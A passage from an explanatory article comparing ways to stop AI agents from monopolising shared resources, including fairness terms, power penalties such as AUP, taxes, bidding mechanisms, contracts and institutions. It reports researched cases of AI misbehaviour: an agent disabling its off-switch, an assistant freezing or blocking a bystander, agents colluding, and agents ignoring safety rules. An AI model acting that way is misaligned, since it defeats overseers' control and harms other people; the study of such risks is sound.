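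The best weights they found were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. That guilt weight would be far too small for the well if agents compared only each day's rewards, since a lockout would still score 9.5. But because apples rarely arrive at the same moment, their agents compare running totals of reward, which fade over time. If a total keeps 95% of its value from one day to the next, a daily lead of ten buckets builds up to 200. The penalty is then 0.05 × 200 = 10 buckets a day, which cancels everything A draws. If the total keeps less than 90%, A still does better with the lockout. So whether the same weight prevents a monopoly depends on how fast the totals fade, which seems to have little to do with fairness.

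The method also requires each agent to see everyone's running total at every step.

### Changing how agents learn

Designers can also leave the rewards alone and change how agents learn from them. A learning agent usually adjusts its parameters along a gradient, the direction in which its result improves fastest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, replace each agent's own gradient with

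$$\tilde{\xi} = \xi_c + \lambda\left(\xi + H_c^{T}\,\xi_c\right)$$

Here $\xi$ contains each agent's gradient for its own loss (the negative of its reward), $\xi_c$ is the gradient for the group's loss, and $H_c$ describes how $\xi_c$ changes with the parameters. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Li and colleagues prove that with the right sign for $\lambda$, the adjustment moves learning towards stable optima of the group's objective and away from unstable points.

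In a two-player toy game, players who followed only their individual gradients got stuck below the best total reward. Players who followed only the group's gradient reached it, but the first player's reward rose and fell sharply along the way. Players who followed the adjusted gradient also reached it, and the first player's reward stayed high. Li and colleagues also report better results than comparable methods in CleanUp, Harvest and a StarCraft II battle with ten agents.

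In the well example, this method has the same weakness as the plain total. The total is ten buckets however A divides the water, so $\xi_c$ and $H_c$ are both zero and only $\lambda\xi$ is left. A learns to take everything if $\lambda$ is positive and to give everything to B if it is negative. No value of $\lambda$ leads to sharing unless the group's objective itself favours sharing, for instance because each extra bucket is worth less than the last.

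The calculation also requires everyone's loss function, which a designer who controls only A is unlikely to have.

### Being considerate

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for the future it leaves to others. In their basic version, the agent acts first and the others act after it has finished. If it finishes in state *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

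$$\gamma\, c \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

Each function *V* estimates how well somebody can expect to do from *s*′, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that this estimate applies. The functions may describe several agents or several guesses about one agent. The number *c*, which Alamdari and colleagues call a caring coefficient, sets how much the others' future counts. If everyone acts at the same time, the agent instead receives *c* times the others' expected reward at every step.

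One of their experiments is much like the well. Two agents each have to make a box in a factory that needs a key, and there is only one key. Each step costs a point. The second agent follows fixed rules, and the first learns with different values of *c*:

| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
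| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Uses the key first, then returns it |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent use the key first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, and the second agent avoids losing 90, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough. In general, the weight has to exceed the ratio of the agent's gain from excluding others to their loss.

At the well, a lockout gives A five more buckets and B five fewer, so the caring coefficient prevents it only if it is above 1, meaning A values B's buckets more than its own. A very small coefficient is enough when A is only giving up a key it no longer needs. With a coefficient above 1, A would give B all ten buckets if it could also hand over its own share. A guilt weight between 0.5 and 1 leads to an equal split instead.

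A again loses no reward by gatekeeping as long as it keeps delivering, because B's reward doesn't change. In the version where A finishes first, A does lose reward if it leaves with the key, because B then has no future supply.

Alamdari and colleagues also propose a version that penalises harm without rewarding help. It replaces $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If the well was open at the start, A has the same reason as before to leave it open. If A already held the lock, A gets no extra reward for opening the well, because B had no access at the start. This version therefore protects whatever distribution existed at the start, including a monopoly.

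### Counting people's options

Gatekeeping escapes all these terms because B's reward stays the same. To detect it, a designer has to measure what B can still do.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot whose entire reward is the power of the people around it. With the exponents they used in their experiment, it is

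$$X_h = \sum_{g} V_h(g)^2, \qquad U = -\left(\sum_h \frac{1}{X_h}\right)^{1.1}$$

Here $V_h(g)$ is the probability that person *h* achieves goal *g* if they want it. If someone can choose any one of *k* outcomes with certainty, $X_h$ is *k*. Squaring the probabilities makes two reliable options worth more than four that each work half the time.

Let B be a person and A the robot. While the well is open, B can draw any whole number of buckets from zero to five, so $X_h$ is 6 and *U* is about −0.14. If A locks B out, only one outcome is possible, so $X_h$ is 1 and *U* is −1. If A instead controls the well and always delivers five buckets, *U* is also −1. This objective therefore penalises gatekeeping, but it scores a fixed delivery of five buckets a day the same as none, because it measures B's choices and not how much water B gets.

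A can avoid the penalty by promising to deliver however many buckets B asks for, up to five. The promise has to be binding because, in the robot's model, people expect the worst behaviour the robot hasn't ruled out. If A hasn't committed to any response, the model treats B as guessing what to ask for. Each outcome then has a probability of 1/6, $X_h$ falls to 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6, and *U* is about −7.2, far below the score for a lockout. A therefore has a strong reason to give up its discretion over the well.

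Heitzig and Potham's robot is rewarded only for *U*, so it has no incentive to take water for itself. A designer who added *U* to a reward for buckets would have to weight *U* by at least 5.8 to outweigh the five buckets that A gains from a lockout.

The sum of $1/X_h$ protects people with few options. Reducing someone from two options to one adds 1/2 to the sum, while giving any number of new options to another person who already has at least two subtracts less than 1/2.

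The objective can still favour a monopoly. Suppose the robot divides the water between two people, and each person's power, measured in bits ($\log_2 X_h$), grows with the square of their share. The whole supply gives one bit and half of it gives a quarter of a bit, perhaps because a small field isn't worth planting. The robot adds up $1/X_h$ for both people, and a lower sum is better. An equal split gives 2 × $2^{-0.25}$ ≈ 1.68, while giving everything to one person gives 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Raising each $1/X_h$ to an exponent above about 3.5 makes the equal split better. Heitzig and Potham expect such cases to be unusual. In a more detailed model, where people pay others to make choices in their favour, an equal split is still best.

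The experiment had one robot and one person in a small grid world. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because it had only one person, the experiment doesn't test the aversion to inequality.

The objective also doesn't limit the robot's own power. In one example, a robot opens boxes of switches, most of which only it can read. It hands over the ones the person can read and moves on to the next box, because finding more switches helps the person more than handing over ones they can't read. The robot ends up controlling more switches than the person.

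### When helping one person limits another

An assistant usually works for one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how such an assistant affects a bystander. They measured empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions give about where the agent will be a few steps later. If all its actions lead to the same place, its empowerment is zero.

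Yang and colleagues generated small grid worlds in which a user and a bystander walk to goals while an assistant moves boxes. One assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to help the user reach an inferred goal. They then counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
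|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective gave the assistant any reason to harm the bystander. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. When it had the ability to freeze the bystander, it often did so if the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's options, which gave it less reason to freeze anyone.

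Any fall in empowerment counts towards these rates, so they show how common the effect is but not how large.

In a preliminary test, researchers trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly.

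Suppose an assistant at the well works for A. With the well open, A and B each have six options, or 2.58 bits. Locking B out gives A eleven options (3.46 bits) and leaves B with one (0 bits). A gains 0.87 bits and B loses 2.58, so the assistant keeps the well open if it puts any weight above about 0.34 on B's empowerment. An equal weight is enough here because the logarithm makes the first few options count most.

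### Penalising the agent's own gain in power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, need no information about anyone else. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, each standing for something it might have been asked to do. It then penalises actions that change how well the agent could do those things:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

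$Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest discounted total of auxiliary reward *i* that the agent could collect after taking action *a*, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The numerator is closely related to a change in POWER, the average value an agent could attain over many reward functions.

Each action is compared with a baseline of doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues considered using the starting state instead, but that would penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause. They also considered using a world in which the agent had never acted, but then an agent might rescue a vase from disposal, collect its reward and throw the vase away again to undo its impact.

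The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalised for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent penalised only for losses could prevent its own shutdown without penalty. The agent is therefore also penalised for seizing control of a shared resource.

Dividing by the total makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. It also limits how large $\lambda$ can usefully be. In the test worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the game, after which the agent can't do anything. The penalty fraction is then 1, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes its task.

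To apply AUP to the well, take the number of buckets available to A each day as the only auxiliary reward, with a discount of 0.996, their default. If A locks the well today, it could collect 10/0.004 = 2,500 discounted buckets. The penalty depends on what A could still do if it waited:

| When A can fit the lock | Buckets attainable if A waits | Penalty fraction | $\lambda$ needed if the lock brings five extra buckets a day | $\lambda$ needed if it brings 1 point once |
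|---|---|---|---|---|
| On any day | 2,495 | 0.002 | about 624,000 | 499 |
| Only today | 1,250 | 1 | 1,250 | 1 |

If A can lock the well on any day, locking it today hardly changes what A could attain, because A could already take the water. The penalty therefore covers only one day's extra five buckets, while A keeps the benefit for as long as the well stays locked. AUP heavily penalises taking control only if the agent would otherwise lose the chance to do so.

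Turner and colleagues describe the same weakness with an off-switch. The agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it does so on the first, the agent stays on indefinitely but incurs only one step's worth of penalty, because it could have waited and disabled the switch on the second. The version of AUP that learns without a model of the world failed this test. They fix this by comparing several steps of inaction. That works for the switch because the chance to disable it passes after two steps, but at the well A can wait indefinitely.

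AUP also penalises an agent for giving up a lock it already holds, which gives an existing monopolist a reason to keep its monopoly. If A can't lock the well again after opening it, its attainable water falls from 2,500 to 1,250 and the penalty fraction is 0.5.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe side effects. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect in one of their test worlds. But the formula doesn't include B. Yang and colleagues object that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence without changing any quantity that AUP tracks. A could also build a helper to hold the key, and the penalty might not count the helper's power as A's.

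### Who counts as another agent?

Inequity aversion protects only agents whose rewards A can observe, so it does not protect someone who draws from the well without being recorded or who arrives next year.

Alamdari and colleagues go furthest in the other direction, with functions that can stand for agents nobody has identified and even for passive processes such as the climate or a waterway. The aquifer under the well could count as another party, although someone would have to decide what is good for it. They don't give a method for obtaining realistic functions, but suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing.

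If the others' rewards are unknown, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proposes that the agent assume they are rewarded for the same kinds of things it is. This works if both agents want water to drink. If the other agent needs water for a field, the first may judge that need by its own thirst and leave far too little.

Heitzig and Potham count only humans' options. If B is an irrigation robot, locking it out does not lower A's reward unless doing so reduces some person's options. They accept that deciding who counts as human could become difficult, but say that every other approach to alignment has the same problem.

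Taking more agents into account doesn't settle conflicts among them. In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, agent 1 can take a short path through agent 2's garden, but agent 2 then loses 20 points. If agent 1 gives agent 2's loss the same weight as its own, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take the longer path too. So an agent with strong concern for one other agent can end up excluding a third.

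### Where do the weights come from?

At the well, the weights that prevent a lockout range from about 0.34 to 624,000. They aren't comparable, because they multiply bits in one case, buckets in another and a fraction in a third. Hughes and colleagues found their weights by trying many values, and note that the designer must also choose how many agents in the group have the extra term.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that caring coefficients could correct for this but suitable values may be hard to find. Whoever sets the coefficients can also use them to favour one agent over another, or make them negative so that the agent tries to harm others.

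Heitzig and Potham avoid part of this problem by using probabilities. A person's chance of reaching a goal lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can claim a larger share by reporting more intense wishes. They also derive their exponents from stated principles, such as protecting a person's last choice. But the designer still decides which outcomes count as separate goals. If the designer counts every half-bucket as a separate goal for B but only whole buckets for A's owner, B appears to have more options with the same amount of water.

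Yang and colleagues used equal weights and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. They leave open whether an assistant should accept a worse result for its own user to protect a bystander, which is also a commercial question for whoever sells the assistant.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting AUP with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible if harmful actions have the largest penalties. It could fail at the well, because fitting a lock, which A can do on any day, has a very small penalty and a large benefit, so A might start locking the well before it does much else.

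*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with one that adjusts while the agent runs, to control how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This suits mistakes that are frequent and small enough to learn from. But a lockout may happen only once, and raising $\lambda$ afterwards doesn't restore the other agents' access to the resource.

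## What if the other agents are selfish, and can payments correct it?

In the well example, each agent could draw at most five buckets a day unless it fitted a lock, so B gained nothing when A held back. Without such a limit, a selfish agent can take whatever a considerate one leaves.

Suppose two agents share a pasture. Agent 1 takes $x_1$ units of grazing and agent 2 takes $x_2$, and every unit is worth less the more they take together. Agent *i* earns

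$$u_i = x_i\,(a - x_1 - x_2)$$

where *a* is what a unit would be worth on an empty pasture. Economists call this a Cournot game.

A selfish agent takes more as long as this raises its own earnings. One more unit brings in $a - x_1 - x_2$, but it also lowers the value of each of the $x_i$ units the agent already takes by 1. The agent stops where the gain equals the loss, which gives

$$x_i = \frac{a - x_j}{2}$$

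where $x_j$ is what the other agent takes. Two selfish agents therefore take *a*/3 each.

Together the agents earn $X(a - X)$, where *X* is the total they take. Their combined earnings are highest at *X* = *a*/2, for example when each takes *a*/4. Two selfish agents each take *a*/3, which is a third more.

Let *a* be 24. The table keeps agent 2 selfish throughout and changes only agent 1's objective:

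| Agent 1's objective | Agent 1 takes | Agent 2 takes | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own earnings | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Its own earnings, but never take more than *a*/4 | 6 | 9 | 54 | 81 | 135 |
| The Nash product of both agents' earnings | 4.8 | 9.6 | 46 | 92 | 138 |
| The total of both agents' earnings | 0 | 12 | 0 | 144 | 144 |

In the second row, agent 1 takes only its half of the group's optimum. Agent 2 responds by taking 3*a*/8, so agent 1 earns less than if it had been selfish.

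In the last row, agent 1 wants the total use to be 12 and doesn't mind who takes it. Suppose both start at 6. Agent 2 raises its take to 9, so agent 1 cuts to 3 to bring the total back to 12. Agent 2 then raises its take to 10.5, and agent 1 cuts to 1.5. They end with agent 2 taking all 12 (*a*/2) and agent 1 taking nothing.

Agent 2 now has the whole resource, though it has not locked anyone out. Agent 1 has followed its objective exactly, and the group's total is as high as it can be, so a designer who measured only the total would rank this outcome first.

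A smaller amount of concern has a smaller effect of the same kind. If agent 1 maximises its own earnings plus *w* times agent 2's, the two settle at

$$x_1 = \frac{(1-w)\,a}{3-w}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{a}{3-w}$$

so agent 1 takes exactly 1 − *w* times as much as agent 2. At *w* = 0.9, agent 2 has 91% of what they take.

If agent 1 follows max-min, caring only about whichever of the two agents is worse off, it takes 8 instead of giving way like this, because taking less would make it the worse-off one. The division stays equal, but the agents overuse the pasture as much as two selfish ones would.

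### A tax on each unit

A transfer can change what agent 2 does even if nobody can rewrite its objective. Economists often recommend charging each agent for the harm it does to others, an idea that goes back to Arthur Pigou.

When agent 1 takes one more unit, every unit that agent 2 takes loses 1 in value, so the harm to agent 2 is $x_2$. If each agent takes *a*/4, this harm is *a*/4, so the right tax is *a*/4 per unit. We can check this by finding the tax that makes selfish agents take that amount. If each pays *t* per unit, two selfish agents take (*a* − *t*)/3 each, and setting this equal to *a*/4 gives *t* = *a*/4. When *a* is 24, the tax is 6 per unit and each agent takes 6 units while remaining selfish.

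To set the right tax, the collector needs to know *a* and the number of agents, *n*. The tax is (*n* − 1)*a*/(2*n*), or 10.8 for ten agents. Larger groups of selfish agents also lose more without the tax, and a group of ten earns only a third of what it could.

The tax leaves both agents worse off if the collector keeps the revenue. Each agent earns 72 from its 6 units and pays 36 in tax, which leaves it with 36, less than the 64 it earned without the tax. If the collector returns the revenue in equal shares, each ends up with 72. But each agent then gets back half of whatever it pays, so a tax of 6 per unit deters it only as much as a tax of 3 would, and the collector has to charge 12 to get the original effect.

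This tax leads to an equal division only because the two agents are alike and pay the same rate. The group's total depends on *X* and not on who takes it, so a 12–0 split maximises it just as well as a 6–6 split. Charging each agent for the actual harm it causes can even protect a monopoly. If agent 2 takes all 12 units, it harms nobody and pays nothing. Agent 1 would gain just under 12 from a first unit but owe 12 for the harm to agent 2, so it takes nothing.

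Charging both agents the same rate avoids this, and so does charging each a rate that rises with its own use. The designer has to decide that the division of the resource matters, because the group's total gives no reason to prefer these taxes.

### Selling shares by bid

In 1997, the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a way to price a resource without knowing what it is worth to anyone. Each agent pays its bid and gets a proportional share of the resource. If three agents bid 30, 10 and 10 dollars for 100 credits, they get 60, 20 and 20 credits, and each pays 50 cents a credit. Network operators often use this mechanism for pricing, according to *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015), and several distributed systems have used it to allocate computing resources.

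Kelly showed that the mechanism maximises the total value of the resource if every agent treats the price as fixed. Each agent then buys credits until one more is worth exactly the price to that agent, so moving a credit from one agent to another can't raise the total.

A large bidder may notice, however, that raising its bid also raises the price of everything it buys. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, analysed what happens if all agents anticipate this. In the Nash equilibrium, each agent that buys anything satisfies

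$$U_i'(d_i)\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{C}\right) = p$$

where $d_i$ is the amount it gets, $U_i'(d_i)$ is what one more unit is worth to it, *C* is the size of the resource and *p* is the price. An agent that holds half of the resource therefore bids as if another unit were worth only half its real value.

In the earlier example of 12 units of computing time, a unit is worth 3 points to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. If the agents treat the price as fixed, A buys all 12 units. If they anticipate their effect on the price, A gets 7.2 units, B gets 4.8 and C gets none. The group then earns 31.2 points instead of 36.

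Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the total value at equilibrium is at least 75% of the maximum, provided that extra units never become more valuable as an agent gets more of them. In the worst case, one agent values each unit at 1 and a great many others value it at about 1/2. Total value is highest when the first agent gets the whole resource, but at equilibrium that agent gets only half, so the efficiency loss in this example comes from preventing a monopoly.

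Later designs reduce that loss. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, have each agent submit a number $\theta_i$ and give out shares in proportion to $\theta_i^{1/\alpha}$, with one price per unit for everybody. At α = 1 this is Kelly's mechanism. As α approaches 0, small differences between the numbers have a larger effect, and the mechanism approaches an auction that the highest bidder wins. They prove that the equilibrium achieves at least

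$$\frac{1 + 2\sqrt{\alpha}}{(1+\sqrt{\alpha})^2}$$

of the maximum total value. Applied to the 12 units, their equilibrium condition gives these shares:

| α | Guaranteed fraction of the maximum total | A's share of the 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kelly) | 75% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 89% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 84% |

The mechanism becomes more efficient by giving more to the agent that values the resource most. In one simulation by Caragiannis and colleagues, ten agents learned what to bid. One valued the whole resource at between 0.9 and 1, and the others valued it at no more than 0.1. The average total value was 0.50 with Kelly's mechanism and 0.92 at α = 0.1, so the first agent got roughly half of the resource in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. Caragiannis and colleagues count the second result as better because they measure total value.

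Kelly's mechanism doesn't guarantee a fair division either. If two agents value a unit at 98 and 1, the first gets 99% of the resource in equilibrium.

A richer agent can get more of the resource even if both agents value it equally. Suppose the whole pool is worth 100 dollars to each of two agents. If both have enough money, each bids 25 dollars and gets half. If one has only 1 dollar, the other does best by bidding 9 and gets 90% of the pool. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) proves that Kelly's mechanism still achieves at least half of the maximum liquid welfare when budgets are limited. But liquid welfare counts an agent's benefit only up to what the agent can pay, so the poorer agent's benefit counts for at most 1 dollar in this example, however much it needs the resource.

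### Language models as bidders

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested agents based on Google's Gemini Pro in Kelly's mechanism and in the same game as the pasture example, with *a* = 15.

In the bidding game, each of two agents valued the whole resource at 2, so the Nash equilibrium was for each to bid 0.5. Agents told to maximise only their earnings for the current round settled on that equilibrium. Yao and colleagues then gave the agents ten rounds and a hint that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, they would all get the same shares for less money. The bids fell to 0.1 or 0.2, and the agents' joint earnings approached the maximum.

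Cooperation here means that the bidders collude to pay the resource's owner less. The division doesn't change as long as they lower their bids together, but low bids make a takeover cheap. If one agent bids 0.1, the other's best bid is about 0.35, which buys 78% of the resource.

In the pasture game, both agents began at the Nash equilibrium of 5 units. One lowered its take to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75, the group's optimum. Yao and colleagues calculated how much weight on the other agent's earnings would explain each move, and found that this weight rose from 0 to 1 over those rounds.

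At a weight of 1, the total-maximising agent in the table gave up everything. The language models behaved differently. When the experimenters made one agent take 5.625, the best selfish reply to 3.75, the other raised its own take to 5. When the first agent then cut back to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

This retaliation makes selfishness less profitable. Two cooperating agents earn about 28.1 each per round. A selfish agent earns 31.6 against one that stays at 3.75, but only 24.6 against one that moves to 5. An agent whose concern for others depends on their behaviour is therefore harder to exploit than one with a fixed weight.

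The cooperation faded near the end, when few rounds were left in which to retaliate, and in the last round an agent took the amount that was best for itself. With more than two agents, cooperation failed if they could see only the total use and not who took what. It also broke down abruptly once the resource was worth much more to one agent than to the other. A potential monopolist is likely to value the resource that much more, so the results are least reassuring in the case that matters most. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on the prompt and the model.

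### A planner that learns the tax

A short calculation gives the right tax in the pasture game, but most economies are too complicated for that. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set taxes while the agents learned how to respond.

In the simulated world, agents with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses. Each agent's utility rises with money and falls with work. The planner sets income tax rates by bracket at the start of each of ten tax years and divides the revenue equally among the agents. It can observe trades but not skills. Its objective is either a sum of the agents' utilities, weighted towards those with low incomes, or equality multiplied by productivity.

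Training the agents and the planner at the same time is unstable, because every change in the tax changes what the agents should do. Zheng and colleagues first let the agents learn under random tax rates, then had the planner improve the rates.

In a one-step economy that fits the assumptions of a tax formula the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula. In one of the larger worlds, with four agents, it raised weighted utility by 8% and equality times productivity by 12% compared with the Saez tax, even though the agents had learned ways to lower their tax bills. In an earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned tax raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with an untaxed market.

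*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on which welfare function the planner maximises, and that the results assume agents can't respond in ways the simulation leaves out. For example, an agent that could move its income to another world might defeat the tax.

Income tax also doesn't directly change who controls the resource. If one agent held every site where materials grow, the tax could redistribute much of its income, but the others would still depend on it for materials.

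### Contracts between the agents

The agents can also arrange transfers among themselves. A selfish agent has no reason to keep a promise to pay, so *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents sign binding contracts.

One agent proposes a rule that moves reward between agents depending on what they do, without creating any new reward. If every agent accepts, the rule applies automatically. If any agent refuses, they play the original game. In CleanUp, for example, an agent that picks apples could offer to pay another agent for each square of river it cleans. Both may gain, because more apples grow.

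Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If a contract makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5, both agents end up with −1.5 when only one defects. Each agent now does better by cooperating, so both have reason to sign.

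Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if selfish agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts to pay each other, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. The proof covers any Markov game in which everyone can observe everything. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one that doesn't rely on threats an agent would have no reason to carry out.

However, the theorem allows a monopoly on the pasture. Without a contract, the two selfish agents earn 64 each, and the most they can earn together is 144. Agent 1 could propose to take all 12 units, pay agent 2 64 to take nothing, and keep the remaining 80. Agent 2 would be no worse off, and the total would be at its maximum. The equality metric would be 0.94 if calculated from earnings, but 0.5, the lowest possible value for two agents, if calculated from what each takes.

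The proposer gets the whole gain in every such equilibrium, because the others will accept a contract that leaves them no better off than having none. Christoffersen and colleagues call this clearly unfair in some settings. Contracts therefore also preserve existing advantages. If A has already locked B out of the well, B gets nothing without a contract and can't count on more with one. A can also veto any contract that would leave it with less water.

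They trained groups of two, four and eight agents in several games, including Harvest and CleanUp. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents together earned about as much as a single controller running all of them, and sometimes more. This is good evidence that contracts can prevent waste, but the totals don't show how the resource was divided among the agents.

The agents in these experiments also cannot break their contracts, because the contracts change their rewards directly. Between real organisations, someone would have to check what each agent did and enforce the payments.

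### A fee that buys one turn

*Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2019) presents a scheme designed specifically to prevent monopolies. Many agents compete for a few resources, such as radio channels, each of which only one agent can use at a time. If two agents try the same resource at once, both fail and incur a penalty.

A polite agent sometimes backs off after such a collision, but a "bully" never does, so it drives the others away and keeps the resource. As in the pasture problem, the bully gains because the others hold back.

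In the scheme, a shared signal such as the date divides time into cycles with enough turns for everyone. Agents that collide back off with a fixed probability, and an agent without a place in the current turn looks for a free resource. Monitors then enforce a limit of one turn per cycle. One way to do this uses artificial cash:

- Each agent starts with, say, 100 tokens, and using a resource costs 100.
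- After a successful turn, the monitor returns 99 tokens. The agent can't afford a second turn in that cycle.
- At the end of the cycle, the fee drops to 99, so the agent can afford one turn again.

An agent could save its tokens until the fee fell to 50 and then take two turns, but with these numbers it would have to wait 69 cycles. By then the others would have settled into their turns, so an extra attempt would usually cause a collision. The monitors can also replace the currency from time to time, which makes saving pointless.

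Danassis and Faltings measured fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when everyone gets the same and 1/*N* when one of *N* agents gets everything. With 256 agents and 16 resources, their scheme scored 1. EXP3, a standard learning algorithm, scored 0.0625, which is the score when 16 agents keep one resource each and the other 240 get nothing. The scheme converged more than 100 times faster than the learning algorithms and worked with as many as 16,384 agents.

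The signal explains part of this result. A version of EXP3 that used it scored between 0.53 and 0.96, depending on the number of resources. Danassis, Erden and Faltings later gave selfish learners in a simulated fishery only a repeating sequence of numbers to observe (*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, 2021). The agents could use it to take turns or leave the fish time to recover. Their total reward rose by 258% on average and the harvest stayed fairly evenly divided, with no change to how the agents were rewarded.

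The agent gets nearly all of its access fee back, so the fee works more as a quota counted in tokens than as a price. Danassis and Faltings add that tokens alone don't keep anyone out, so the monitors still need punishments, such as refusing to relay messages from a device that exceeds its limit. Unlike a bidding system that uses real money, this scheme gives every agent the same budget, so a rich agent can't buy more turns.

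### The case for institutions

All these schemes need something outside the agents, such as a tax collector, a court or a monitor. In 2026, several researchers argued that AI agents need such institutions in addition to good training.

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually well-aligned agents can still produce unsafe results together when they share finite resources. They point to teams of software agents that already compete for computing power, public databases and code. They propose studying such teams as governed systems, but say they don't yet have all the answers.

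Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, offer a more detailed proposal. They want a "governance graph" that sets out who may do what, what others can observe, which actions carry a cost and how evidence is recorded. The aim is to make following the rules each agent's best response. They give three reasons why training isn't enough:

- An agent may acquire goals that its developer didn't intend.
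- It may ignore its safety rules when they get in the way of a goal.
- Agents that behave well individually may end up colluding.

The pasture game supports a simpler version of this argument. Agent 1 had exactly the goal its designer wrote and followed it perfectly, but agent 2 still got everything, so better training of agent 1 would not have helped.

The first two reasons also make the proposal harder to carry out. A fine deters an agent only if it takes away something the agent wants. If an agent has goals that nobody intended, the designer may not know what it wants. Physical limits, such as refusing further access, would still work.

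Who can run an institution depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. If one organisation governs every agent, it can set their objectives and tax them as it likes. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each must accept limits on its own agents. On the open internet, there is no central authority to collect a tax, and any control depends on public infrastructure and collective action. Selfish agents from unknown owners are most likely to appear on the open internet, where payments are hardest to enforce.

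An institution that can shut agents out controls access to the resource. If it is an agent, it can become a monopolist in the sense used here, even if it never consumes anything. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that some human institutions have served the common good and others have served coercive regimes. A planner or monitor therefore needs a well-written objective too. The joint objectives that failed in a single agent may work better in that role, because a planner that maximises the Nash product can tax the selfish agent, while a herder with the same objective can only take less.

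The agents' own objectives still affect how much an institution has to do. If both agents on the pasture give each other's earnings a weight of *w*, the tax needed to reach the group's optimum falls from *a*/4 to (1 − *w*)*a*/4. At *w* = 0.5, the tax is 3 instead of 6, so mistakes in setting it matter less.

If only agent 1 has this concern, a tax of 4 on both agents corrects the overuse by bringing the total to 12. Agent 1 is still at a disadvantage, because it takes 4 units while agent 2 takes 8.

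Whether a tax works can also depend on how an objective is worded. Suppose agent 1 again maximises the total, agent 2 is selfish, and both pay a tax of 6 per unit. If agent 1 treats the tax as money lost, it takes nothing and agent 2 takes 9. If it counts the revenue as still the group's, each takes 6.

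## How do agents get round an objective meant to restrain them?

The designer of an objective usually assumes that it lists everything that matters, that an agent can't hand its power to another agent, that every agent has one name and that the agents compete. If one of these assumptions is false, an agent can score perfectly and still control the shared resource. The plan with the highest score may use something the objective doesn't cover, so the agent doesn't have to look for a loophole.

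### What the objective leaves out

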